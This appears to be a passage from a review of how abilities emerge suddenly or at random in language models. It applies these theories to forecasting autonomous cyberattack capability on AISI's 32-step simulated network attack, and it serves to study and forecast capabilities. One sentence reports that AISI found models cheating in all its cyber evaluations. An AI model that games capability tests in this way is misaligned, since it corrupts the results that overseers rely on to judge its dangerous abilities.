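A grammar task produced a similar split. The networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. The rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where only the second produces a correct question. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. Most six-layer networks scored 100% and some scored 0%, because each applied one rule consistently, but not always the correct one. An assessor who moved from a three-layer network to one of the six-layer networks that failed would have seen accuracy fall from around 70% to 0%.

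The evidence from real language models is weaker. In the experiment with partly reset Qwen2.5 models, the copies with half a billion parameters split into a low-scoring and a high-scoring group when exam questions made up 10% of the training mix, while the copies with 1.5 billion parameters all scored around the guessing rate or better. The split also appeared in the loss on the exam questions, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it. The loss on the training text did not split. But these copies were recovering an ability the original model had already learned, and the low-scoring group mainly lacked the right answer format. The larger copies also went through their training data five times and the smaller ones only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference between them.

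### Skills that appear at a random step

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same randomness in language models trained from scratch. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In their main test, a model read a string of numbers followed by the same string without its last number, and had to supply the missing number. They counted the skill as present if the correct token was the model's most likely prediction at the end of training. They then searched earlier snapshots for the first that passed.

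Some of the smaller models never learned to copy the string, but all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million did. The training step at which the skill appeared varied widely between seeds, but larger models learned it earlier on average. Baherwani and colleagues found the same general pattern on three other tasks: completing a word that had appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and working out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Even small models learned the word-completion task early in training, but most models with around 124 million parameters never learned to identify the recipient.

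In one of the largest models, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training and then rose to about 0.6 in a very short interval, according to *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), a plain-language account of the research. Pythia's snapshots are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. If nearly all the gain fell between two snapshots halfway through the 143,000 steps, the transition width would be at most 1.014. The two-weight model gives a width of 1.9 from a typical starting point, so a transition this narrow suggests that several parts of the mechanism depended on one another.

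Baherwani and colleagues argue that the scoring method did not cause the leap, because probability is a continuous measure, but this is only partly convincing. When the loss on a token falls from 7 to 4 nats, its probability rises from 0.1% to just 1.8%, which would look flat on their graph. The model may therefore have made progress that the curve doesn't show, although the last part of the rise was clearly fast.

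### Copying attention patterns backwards

To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first snapshot that had a skill with the one just before it. They ran the earlier model on the same text, but replaced the attention pattern of a single head with the pattern from the later model. This changed which tokens the head drew from, while the information it processed still came from the earlier model. They tested every head this way and picked the 16 whose replacement patterns most raised the probability of the correct answer.

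Replacing the attention patterns of these heads together recovered most of the gain. In the copying task, one head had started to attend to the previous token and another to the number the model needed to copy. In the task with two people, a head that had put much of its attention on the wrong name moved most of it to the right one. No single head produced the whole improvement, and replacing more heads had a larger effect.

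This is causal evidence that the earlier model lacked little besides the right attention patterns. Some of the measured effect may come from selection, since the researchers chose the heads for their effect on the same example they used to test them. The earlier snapshot was only 1,000 steps from success, and the other parts of the skill may have taken most of the run to develop, so the experiment doesn't show that attention patterns were the main obstacle earlier in training.

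Each test used a single example because different examples of the same task became solvable at different training steps. When the 410-million-parameter models copied two different examples, about six of the 16 heads they relied on for each were the same on average, compared with one or two expected by chance. The models therefore seem to have reused part of a mechanism without applying it to every example at the same time. Scores on a benchmark with many examples could rise gradually even if the model learned to answer each example suddenly.

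### Why some patterns take longer to find

Natural text has no single correct attention pattern, so Baherwani and colleagues built two artificial tasks that each have one. In the first, the network read a string of bits and produced another string of the same length. Each output bit was the parity of its own fixed set of input bits. A one-layer network learned the output bits one at a time. With each drop in the loss, one or two heads shifted from attending evenly to attending to the relevant inputs.

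Difficulty depended on the length of the string and how many input bits mattered. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* relates this to the number of possible patterns, which is largest when half the input bits matter.

| Input length | Possible patterns per output bit when half the inputs matter | Result after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 70 | Learned, however many inputs mattered |
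| 16 bits | 12,870 | Little or no progress when about half mattered |
| 32 bits | About 601 million | Almost always failed, unless one input or all 32 mattered |

The number of patterns matches the difficulty well, but networks don't necessarily search through the patterns blindly. In the earlier parity experiments, Barak and colleagues found steady hidden progress, which a blind search would not produce.

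The second task used cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. The network had to work out which of 256 rules applied and continue the sequence. The correct attention pattern was equally simple at every row length, but longer rows made the plateau longer and the drop in loss more abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers pushed its attention towards the right cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps at any length. Increasing the number of rules or colours generally left the plateau unchanged. Because the researchers kept the number of tokens per training step fixed, longer rows meant fewer sequences per step, which may account for some of the delay.

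More attention heads helped on both tasks. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has its own chance of finding the right pattern, which would explain why larger language models learn skills earlier and more reliably. But size alone isn't enough, since networks with 8 or 12 layers failed on the parity task where a one-layer network succeeded. MLP-Mixer, an architecture that learns fixed connections between positions instead of using attention, learned parity about ten times as fast as a transformer but did worse on cellular automata.

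Earlier training can also change when abilities appear. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models first on artificial sequences and then on ordinary text. These models tended to learn to repeat words sooner than models trained only on text, but showed no such tendency for continuing numbered lists. The researchers treat this result as preliminary because they used four seeds and the runs varied widely.

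They also acknowledge two larger limits. All their language models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills are elementary. The artificial tasks are also limited because their correct patterns depend on fixed positions, whereas an induction head has to find its target from the content of the text.

### Stable averages, different answers

The ten-seed Pythia runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that training is largely stable. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar across seeds for models of the same size. The only exceptions among the 50 runs were two 410-million-parameter models whose training loss had spiked. *PolyPythias* also argues that core language functions appear at a consistent stage of training, whatever the model's size or seed.

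The two studies measured different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that skills appear at random. Van der Wal and colleagues also compared individual answers, using a score that is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Models with different seeds scored about 0.5, which means two models would give the same answer about 62% of the time on four-option questions with evenly spread answers. They can have similar accuracy while getting different questions right.

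The differences between runs are greatest for uncommon words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the full probability distributions of five Pythia runs at each model size. The runs became more alike until about step 256, while they were learning how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though every run was getting better at predicting text. After that they slowly became more alike again, with larger models doing so faster. On infrequent tokens, however, the finished models agreed less than they had before training.

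How often a skill is useful may therefore reconcile the results. Induction and basic grammar help with so much text that every run learns them early. Copying a long string of numbers helps far less often, so random differences between runs have more time to affect when each one learns it. The quanta model predicts that rare skills are learned late, but not at random times, so it would need an additional source of variation to explain why the runs differ.

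### A sudden change at a regular time

Some sudden changes happen at predictable points. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence. In all three of their runs, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, so the transition width of that drop is about 1.5 or less.

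The drop had two stages. First, some attention heads abruptly began to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Chen and colleagues also saw these changes with continuous measures.

They then changed the training objective to reward or penalise attention between grammatically related words. The table shows the results after 100,000 steps.

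| Attention between related words | Loss on hidden words | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% |

Penalising the attention pattern throughout training removed the sudden improvement in grammar, so the pattern's formation probably caused that improvement. The penalised model still scored 67% on a test where guessing gives 50%, so a model can gain some grammatical ability without the pattern. Across training runs with different random seeds, the strength of the pattern didn't correlate with the model's grammatical ability.

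The timing also depended on what else the model was learning. Under the penalty, it learned an alternative strategy at around step 6,000. Removing the penalty before then let the grammatical pattern appear, sometimes earlier than usual. If the penalty lasted much longer, the pattern never appeared in its usual abrupt form. Removing the penalty during the switch to the alternative strategy produced the worst models. A small difference at a critical moment can have a lasting effect, which may be one reason different seeds lead to different outcomes.

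### Breakthroughs under a smooth curve

If sudden changes are common, most of them must cancel out in the average loss. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA, a method for finding these changes without deciding in advance which skills to look for. POLCA first chooses directions in parameter space along which the loss has the highest curvature. For each token, it then estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement in each direction. Finally, it clusters tokens whose loss changes at similar times along the same direction. Each cluster may correspond to a skill.

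The researchers tested POLCA on a 9-million-parameter network learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but not the cases that required carrying. In the best such group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA group. After the average loss had levelled off, 36% of the POLCA groups and none of the ordinary-loss groups had what the researchers define as a hidden breakthrough.

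In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 retained directions contained at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some pairs of groups, an update that improved predictions for one made them worse for the other.

This method makes it possible to study tokens that depend on several skills. Such tokens had made the quanta model hard to test. But the results don't show that the model's abilities improved suddenly. Loss can fall sharply along one direction while rising along another, so the model's predictions may still improve smoothly. The definition of a breakthrough is also generous. A curve qualifies if its greatest acceleration comes after the average loss has levelled off. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the 36% figure measures when changes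 happened, not how steep they were. Kangaslahti and colleagues needed frequent snapshots and a lot of computation, and they say that both would be obstacles in larger models.

### What larger models add

Some studies have trained models with billions of parameters from several seeds, but they mostly report average scores. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) uses three seeds in each of several set-ups. In two of these set-ups, the standard deviation of the average benchmark score was 0.41 and 0.56 percentage points with 1.34 billion parameters, and 0.09 and 0.03 points with 3.33 billion. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores of 54.0, 54.3 and 54.5 for three models with 3 billion parameters.

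Such small differences don't rule out large differences in individual skills. Suppose that a set of benchmarks has 10,000 questions and that each run has an independent 50% chance of learning to answer each one. The standard deviation of the average score would be only 0.5 percentage points, even though the runs would differ on many questions. Real questions share skills, so their outcomes would be correlated and the average would vary more.

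Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports larger effects. Among models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, changing the starting weights or data order could shift accuracy on a benchmark by 2 to 4%. All of the models could only guess on a simple test of two-step reasoning, which gave the birth years of three people, stated that three others were each born in the same year as one of them, and asked for the others' birth years. Because no run learned this skill, the test can't show variation between seeds, and researchers would need larger models or longer training to see whether the skill appears at random.

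Allen-Zhu also suggests that the training data affect how predictably a skill appears. A model trained on one-step and three-step problems but no two-step ones may learn to solve the three-step problems at an unpredictable point after very long training. In his artificial tasks, he included problems of intermediate difficulty so that advanced skills would appear early and consistently. This fits the earlier finding that useful partial solutions shorten plateaus, and implies that a developer could make a skill's appearance more predictable by changing the data.

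The most relevant models may be the ten Llama-2 models with 7 billion parameters that Madaan and colleagues trained from different seeds, but Van der Wal and colleagues noted in 2025 that the 21 snapshots from those runs were not public. Nobody appears to have repeated the search for random onsets in models of that size.

### One draw from a distribution

A theory of skill acquisition might still predict how likely a model is to have a skill. One way to calculate this probability is to treat the onset time as random, since a finished model has the skill only if onset came before training ended. Suppose that runs last 143,000 steps, as in Pythia, and that onset times follow a log-normal distribution with a typical spread of a factor of two around the median. If the median onset is 200,000 steps, 31% of runs learn the skill before training ends. If larger models have a median of 100,000 steps,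 70% do, and at 50,000 steps, 94% do. The share of successful runs would therefore rise gradually with model size even if each run learned the skill almost instantly.

Longer training helps a run that is just slow to acquire an ability, but it may not help one that has converged on the wrong solution, like the six-layer networks that learned the wrong grammar rule. A forecast would have to account for both kinds of failure.

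An assessor of frontier models sees only one draw from this distribution. Suppose five successive models each have a known, independent chance of having a certain skill.

| Model | Chance that it has the skill | Chance that it is the first to have it |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 50% | 32% |
| Fourth | 70% | 22% |
| Fifth | 90% | 9% |

The best forecast is that the skill will first appear in the third model. Even with exactly correct probabilities, this forecast is wrong about two times in three. There is also a 15% chance that the second model has the skill and the third lacks it. An assessor who found no trace of the skill in one model could not conclude that models of that size cannot learn it.

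Nobody knows these probabilities for any skill of a frontier model. Researchers can estimate them for small models by repeating the training run, but even if ten out of ten runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 74% (at 95% confidence). Extrapolating to a model hundreds of times larger requires a theory of how the success rate changes with scale, and experiments so far have shown only that it usually rises.

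The copying results suggest that chance matters most for skills near the limit of what a model can learn. By 160 million parameters, every run had learned to copy the string, so one could safely predict that a larger model would learn it too. But a larger model has other skills at its limit, and no one has tested whether those depend as much on the random seed.

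## What do these theories predict for complex hazardous abilities?

Researchers have found random onsets in simple skills, such as copying a string of numbers. A network attack is far more complicated, because the intruder has to find weaknesses, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and follow a plan for hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built a simulated attack of this kind and run several generations of models on it, so we can compare each theory's predictions with the results.

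### The Last Ones

AISI calls the simulation "The Last Ones". The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) describes it as a network of around 20 machines in four sections. The model starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that AISI counts the steps a model completes, but the model receives no signal until it has finished the whole task. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens.

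AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported the first complete attack. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16 steps over 10 attempts and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

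UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) jointly reported newer results. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average and finished once in 10 attempts. The most capable US models reached 28.5 steps on average, and the two best finishing rates were 6 and 7 out of 10.

We can extend this series back to November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which dates from that month. The joint assessment puts GLM-5.2 at step 11. Successive leading models therefore averaged about 11 steps in November, 16 in February, 22 in April and 28.5 by July. They finished no attacks in November or February, 3 in 10 in April, and 6 or 7 in 10 by July.

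This series contains no jump, because success never goes from near zero to reliable between one result and the next. But ten attempts per model are too few to be precise. Mythos Preview finished three times and Opus 4.6 never did, yet if the two models were equally good, all three finishes would still go to Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance.

The simulated network is also easier to attack than many real ones because it has no active defenders and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which could inflate some scores.

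### What each theory predicts

The table applies the theories to this attack.

| Theory | What triggers the gain | What assessors must measure beforehand | Predicted shape | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta model | Enough parameters and training to learn the rarest skill needed | Use frequency and difficulty of every skill involved | Many small steps, or a jump if the last few skills are about equally rare | Networks learn equally difficult skills in an order unrelated to use frequency |
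| Prerequisites | The last missing part | Which skills depend on which, with a separate test of each | No finished attacks, then a steep rise | A model finishes without a supposed prerequisite |
| Slow emergence (Arora and Goyal) | Lower excess loss | Excess loss on relevant text, and how many skills the attack combines | A gradually rising minimum level of ability | Ability falls below the guaranteed minimum |
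| Percolation | Enough combinations of skills in the training text | How many pairs of skills the text combines | A kink, then a rise that is steeper for advanced skills | Models succeed with most unseen combinations before the threshold |
| Loss threshold | Pretraining loss below a fixed value | That value, taken from a model that has already crossed it | Flat, then a kink | Models with equal loss on the same training text differ in ability |
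| Interdependent parts, as in induction heads | The end of a plateau in training | How many parts must develop together, and how far each has developed | Abrupt during training, with a jump between models only if some runs stop too early | Frequent snapshots show steady growth from the start |
| Random onset | Chance, usually with better odds for larger models | How often repeated training runs acquire the skill | Abrupt in each run, gradual in the share of successful runs | Repeated runs acquire the skill at the same point |

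Most rows need a measurement that doesn't exist for a network attack.

Slow emergence is the only theory in the table whose rate we can compare with AISI's results. Arora and Goyal's calculation implies that combining twice as many skills equally well takes about 100 times the compute. The leading models doubled their average from 11 to 22 steps in about five months. A developer whose training compute quadruples every year would have less than doubled it in that time. If each step is roughly one more skill to combine, the models improved far faster than the minimum rate the theory predicts.

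This comparison means that assessors can't use the theory's slow pace to estimate how much time they have. It doesn't refute the theory, which sets no maximum and doesn't cover reinforcement learning. A step in an attack is also not the same as a skill.

Some general theories of emergence make even fewer testable predictions. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent intelligence as the existence of a limit, meaning that performance approaches a definite value as data, model size and training steps all grow without bound. The paper proves conditions on a network's layers under which this limit exists, and concludes that architectures like GPT-2 satisfy them while those like GPT-1 do not. This could help explain why one architecture keeps benefiting from scale and another doesn't. But the theory doesn't predict the scale at which any particular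 skill appears, so it makes no prediction about the 32 steps.

### If every step is equally hard

A simple probability calculation for the 32-step attack requires no theory of learning. Suppose a model gets past each step it reaches with the same probability, p, and an attempt ends at the first step it fails. The model then finishes the attack with probability p^32 and completes p + p² + … + p^32 steps on average.

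| Pass rate per step (p) | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 97% | 20.1 | 38% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |

An assessor who looked only at finished attacks would see the success rate go from 3% to 72% as the pass rate rose from 90% to 99%. Counting completed steps gives more warning, because at a pass rate of 90% the model already completes more than a quarter of the attack on average, although it almost never finishes.

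For Opus 4.6, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a pass rate of about 95.3% per step. The model should then finish about 22% of its attempts, or about two in ten, but it finished none. If it had a 22% chance of finishing each attempt, it would still fail all ten about 9% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence against a constant pass rate. The other models allow a stronger check.

| Model | Average steps | Implied pass rate per step | Expected finishes in 10 | Actual finishes in 10 |
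|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 92.3% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 95.3% | 2.2 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 95.8% | 2.5 | 1 |
| Mythos Preview (April) | 22 | 97.6% | 4.6 | 3 |
| Leading US models (July) | 28.5 | 99.3% | 8.0 | 6 and 7 |

The zero for GLM-5.2 follows from the joint assessment, which names only closed models as having finished before Kimi K3. In every row, the calculation predicts more finishes than occurred. For the first four models together, it predicts about 10 finishes in 40 attempts, but there were 4. If we treat the averages as exact, a shortfall that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

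The unfinished attempts also got further than a constant pass rate implies. Three of Mythos Preview's ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 for the overall average to be 22. With a constant pass rate, they would have averaged 13. This is the same discrepancy in another form, but it suggests that fewer attempts fail early, and more fail somewhere in the middle, than a constant pass rate predicts.

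Assuming a constant pass rate per step still gives a rough estimate of how fast the finishing rate could rise. For it to go from 10% to 90%, the failure rate per step must fall from 6.9% to 0.33%, a factor of 21. Between Opus 4.6 and the leading models in July, the implied failure rate per step fell from 4.7% to 0.7% in about five months, halving roughly every two months. At that pace, the rise from 10% to 90% would take about eight months. Testing every new model would therefore give assessors several intermediate results, but they could miss the rise entirely if they tested only once a year.

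### Bottlenecks

The average number of steps a model completes is a poor guide to how often it finishes a task. If a model completes the first 16 steps of a 32-step task on every attempt and then fails, it averages 16 steps but never finishes. A model that fails at the first step in half its attempts and finishes the rest has the same average.

A model can average 16 steps of a 32-step attack while having almost every skill that the attack requires. Suppose that it always passes some steps and never passes the others, and that the impossible steps are equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence. A model that lacks three of the 32 skills then completes about 7 steps on average. With two missing it completes 10, with one missing 15.5, and with none missing all 32. Even a score with partial credit can therefore rise abruptly when the model learns the last skill, because an attempt that stops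 at step 16 doesn't test the model on steps 17 to 32.

A model can also pass a hard step some of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that step 18 is the only bottleneck and a model passes each of the other 31 steps 99% of the time.

| Pass rate at step 18 | Average steps completed | Attempts that finish |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16 | 3% |
| 55% | 22 | 40% |
| 100% | 27 | 73% |

The first two rows are close to the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so one skill going from 4% to 55% could explain the whole difference between those models, without any change in the other 31 steps. But the July average of 28.5 is higher than the table's average for a model that always passes the bottleneck, so other steps must have become more reliable too.

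There is some direct evidence of bottlenecks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. If the two models differed by a fixed amount at every step, GLM-5.2 should have fallen behind from the beginning. AISI cautions that a stall doesn't show what is missing. The model may lack a particular cybersecurity skill, or it may be unable to keep a long plan going.

AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", contains industrial control equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so AISI could draw no conclusion about its ability to attack industrial systems. A later version completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts. The model may have acquired the industrial skills between the two versions, or the first version may already have had them but been unable to reach the equipment.

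Assessors need to know where each attempt stopped to tell whether a model has a low pass rate throughout or lacks a single skill. If the model passes each step 95.3% of the time, about two in ten attempts should fail within the first five steps, about two should finish, and the rest should stop at various steps in between. If it lacks one skill, every attempt should stop at the same step. The graph published with AISI's April results shows each model's average and the range between its best and worst attempts, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

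If the pass rate is low throughout, the completion rate rises gradually as the model improves. If one skill is missing and the model passes the other steps 99% of the time, the completion rate jumps from zero to 73% once the model learns that skill reliably. A plateau followed by a phase change during training could cause that jump between two successive models. Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 attempts, which doesn't look like a completed transition of this kind unless the new skill was still unreliable.

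### Why use frequency can't yet be measured

The quanta model can predict when the missing skill will arrive only if we know how often that skill is useful in the training text. Nobody knows this for any step of the attack, and it is hard to find out for several reasons.

The first difficulty is identifying the component skills. For example, stealing a password from one machine and using it on another draws on programming, reading error messages, knowing how networks check identities, and remembering which options remain untried, so the attack as a whole is almost certainly polygenic. Most of these skills also help predict harmless text, such as manuals, code and questions on technical forums, so counting documents about hacking would miss most of the text that teaches them.

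Even with a complete list of skills, researchers couldn't easily measure how much each one improves predictions. A direct comparison needs two models that differ only in that skill, and two versions of a frontier model usually differ in many skills.

Small errors in the estimates would also tend to make the forecast too early. Suppose that the attack depends on ten skills that appear equally rare, and that each estimate of use frequency is typically off by a factor of three, in either direction. The attack becomes possible only when the network has learned the rarest of the ten, which is likely to be about five times as rare as estimated. With the exponents used earlier for the quanta model, the network would need about 26 times the predicted compute. For a developer whose compute quadruples every year, the forecast would be more than two years too early, even though the individual estimates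 were right on average. If an alternative route through the network needs fewer rare skills, the forecast could instead be too late.

The frequency of relevant training text may be easier to control, though not necessarily to measure, when a hazard depends on specific facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes *Deep Ignorance*, an experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models didn't acquire the targeted knowledge, and later fine-tuning couldn't easily restore it. The researchers reduced the frequency of the relevant text to almost zero without having to measure it exactly. This approach would be much harder to apply to network attacks, because developers would have to remove much of the text that teaches a model to program and administer computers.

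Another problem is that much of the ability develops after pretraining. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a 2026 news report, states that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that its security skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. If so, counting the security exercises in its training would also be a poor way to predict the ability. The relevant number would be how often the skills the attack requires were rewarded on other tasks.

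Reinforcement learning could also make the ability arrive abruptly or gradually, depending on how the developer assigns rewards, and none of the theories in the table covers this. If a developer trained a model on complete attacks and rewarded only those that succeeded, a model with a pass rate of 70% per step would earn a reward about once in 90,000 attempts. At 80% it would be once in 1,260, and at 90% once in 29. Training would do almost nothing at first, then speed up as rewards became common, much as gradients start small and grow when several parts of a circuit depend on one another. Rewarding each completed step would remove most of the delay.

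### Why a map of the attack is not a map of the skills

The prerequisite theory requires a dependency graph, which records which skills a network must have before it can learn others. Security researchers use attack trees, which look similar but set out the conditions an attacker must meet before each action. Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models, uses them in its test *CyScenarioBench*. An attack tree shows that an intruder needs a password before logging in, but this doesn't mean that a network must learn to steal passwords before it can learn to use them. A model could learn to use passwords much earlier, from ordinary text about system administration.

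The results for Kimi K3 show that a plausible guess about prerequisites can be wrong. The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 weaknesses in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. In the most severe outcome, the attacker can run any program on the target machine. The most capable models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. An assessor who considered this ability a prerequisite for a complete network attack would have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't carry one out. Yet it finished The Last Ones in one of 10 attempts, presumably because the simulated network doesn't require such difficult attacks. Lacking this ability would still matter against a target that can't be breached by easier means.

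A new model may also lack some of the skills its predecessor had. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. The quanta model, in which networks learn skills in one fixed order, doesn't account for this, although differences between training runs or in later training could. Assessors may need to retest skills in each new model that they have already checked in the previous one.

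### Jumps that come from the test budget

The theories describe what a network has learned by the end of training, but whether it finishes a 20-hour attack also depends on how much computation it can use during the attempt. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An assessor who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have recorded no successes, even for models that finish most of the time at 100 million. Raising the limit to 100 million would then make the measured success rate jump with no change in the models.

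Limits of this size are common in testing. For its narrower cyber tasks, AISI long limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare models over time. It measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with an 80% success rate. For frontier models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with the higher limit.

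A fixed token limit also hides a model's ability on the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the tokens needed to complete a task grow as the human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. If an attack that takes a person 20 hours needs at least 30 million tokens, one that takes 200 hours would need at least 150 to 300 million. A model that could finish the longer attack with more tokens would score zero on it in an evaluation limited to 100 million. An attacker might not face the same limit, since AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85.

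Feedback and repeated attempts also affect results. McFadyen and colleagues found that letting models submit more than one answer improved results on all five of their main benchmarks, which cover software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. They recommend that evaluators compare generations of models under the same rules and over a wide range of budgets. For the 32-step attack, this would at least keep evaluators from mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model.

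### The safety argument from phase changes

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that phase changes "undermine our ability to forecast" what a model will be able to do, and applies this argument to hazardous capabilities. If a small increase in scale or training time can produce a new ability, testing a model partway through training provides little assurance about the finished model. For the same reason, scaling laws fitted to small models provide little assurance about larger ones.

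The examples behind this argument are mostly elementary skills, such as induction, grammar and arithmetic. They show that individual skills can arrive quickly during training, but a complex ability needs many skills at once, and these may arrive at different times. AISI's results are more relevant to complex hazardous abilities. It describes the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as among the largest it has seen since testing began. The later version of Mythos Preview also shows that an assessment can become outdated within weeks, even if no new model is released. AISI points out that further work on the same model can change estimates of what frontier models can do.

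The reply is that an ability with many parts should show partial progress first. People who test models more often assume this than defend it at length. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks "precursors", which it defines as skills upstream of hazardous capabilities. It describes models completing cyber tasks at apprentice level in 2023 and at the level of an expert with ten years' experience in 2025. Arora and Goyal's slow emergence gives the reply some theoretical support, but it provides only a minimum rate of progress, not a safety argument.

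For The Last Ones, the reply has held up fairly well so far. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 completed half of the attack on average, so it was not very surprising when the next leading model finished it. Assessors could tell that the ability was close, but not whether the next model would finish three attempts in ten or nearly all of them, because that depended on whether Opus 4.6 was slightly unreliable at every step or blocked at one.

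The reply is weaker when assessors test the parts separately. Irregular reports that models often do well on individual tasks, such as writing code or analysing a network, but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence, follow a branching plan or recover from their own mistakes. If the ability to combine the parts develops in its own phase change, a model that already passes every separate test could become able to complete the attack with no new warning. AISI's step count partly avoids this problem because the model has to carry its own work from one step to the next.

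Partial progress can also lead people to expect too much. Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored far above the company's Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development but only modestly above Mythos Preview, according to its system card. Someone who had extrapolated from the large gain in April would have expected a bigger improvement. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether the April models were an isolated break from the earlier trend or part of a new, faster one.

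The reply also depends on someone knowing which steps to count. AISI's staff designed the route through the network, so they could divide it into 32 steps and see how far a model got. If nobody has broken down a hazardous ability like this, a model that lacks one part would fail just as a model that lacks thirty would.

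## Can a coming jump be detected before it happens?

When two models fail every attempt at a task, one can still be much closer to succeeding than the other. One may need only a better prompt, while the other lacks a mechanism that no prompt can supply. Researchers have tried to measure how close a model is by training it briefly on the task, by changing its activations while it runs, and by tracking a mechanism as it forms. The first two methods are forms of elicitation, which covers any attempt to bring out an ability that a model doesn't show with ordinary prompts.

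### Forecasting from fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and more examples move the starting point further. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this shift to forecast when larger models would manage a task with only a few examples in the prompt. They describe performance at pretraining loss L as

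A · max(E − L, 0) + B.

This is a flat line at B that starts to climb, with slope A, once the loss falls below E. The starting point E depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C.

The forecast takes four steps.

1. Take six to nine snapshots from the training of a model that still performs at about chance.
2. Fine-tune each snapshot on random subsets of the task's examples, with two subsets of each size.
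3. Fit A, B, k, a and C to all the scores together, giving the small subsets more weight.
4. Set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt and calculate E.

Suppose the fit gives k = 0.02, a = 1.5 and C = 1.8. The ability then appears at a loss of 2.16 after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and at 2.00 after 100. The forecast for five examples in a prompt is a loss of 1.84.

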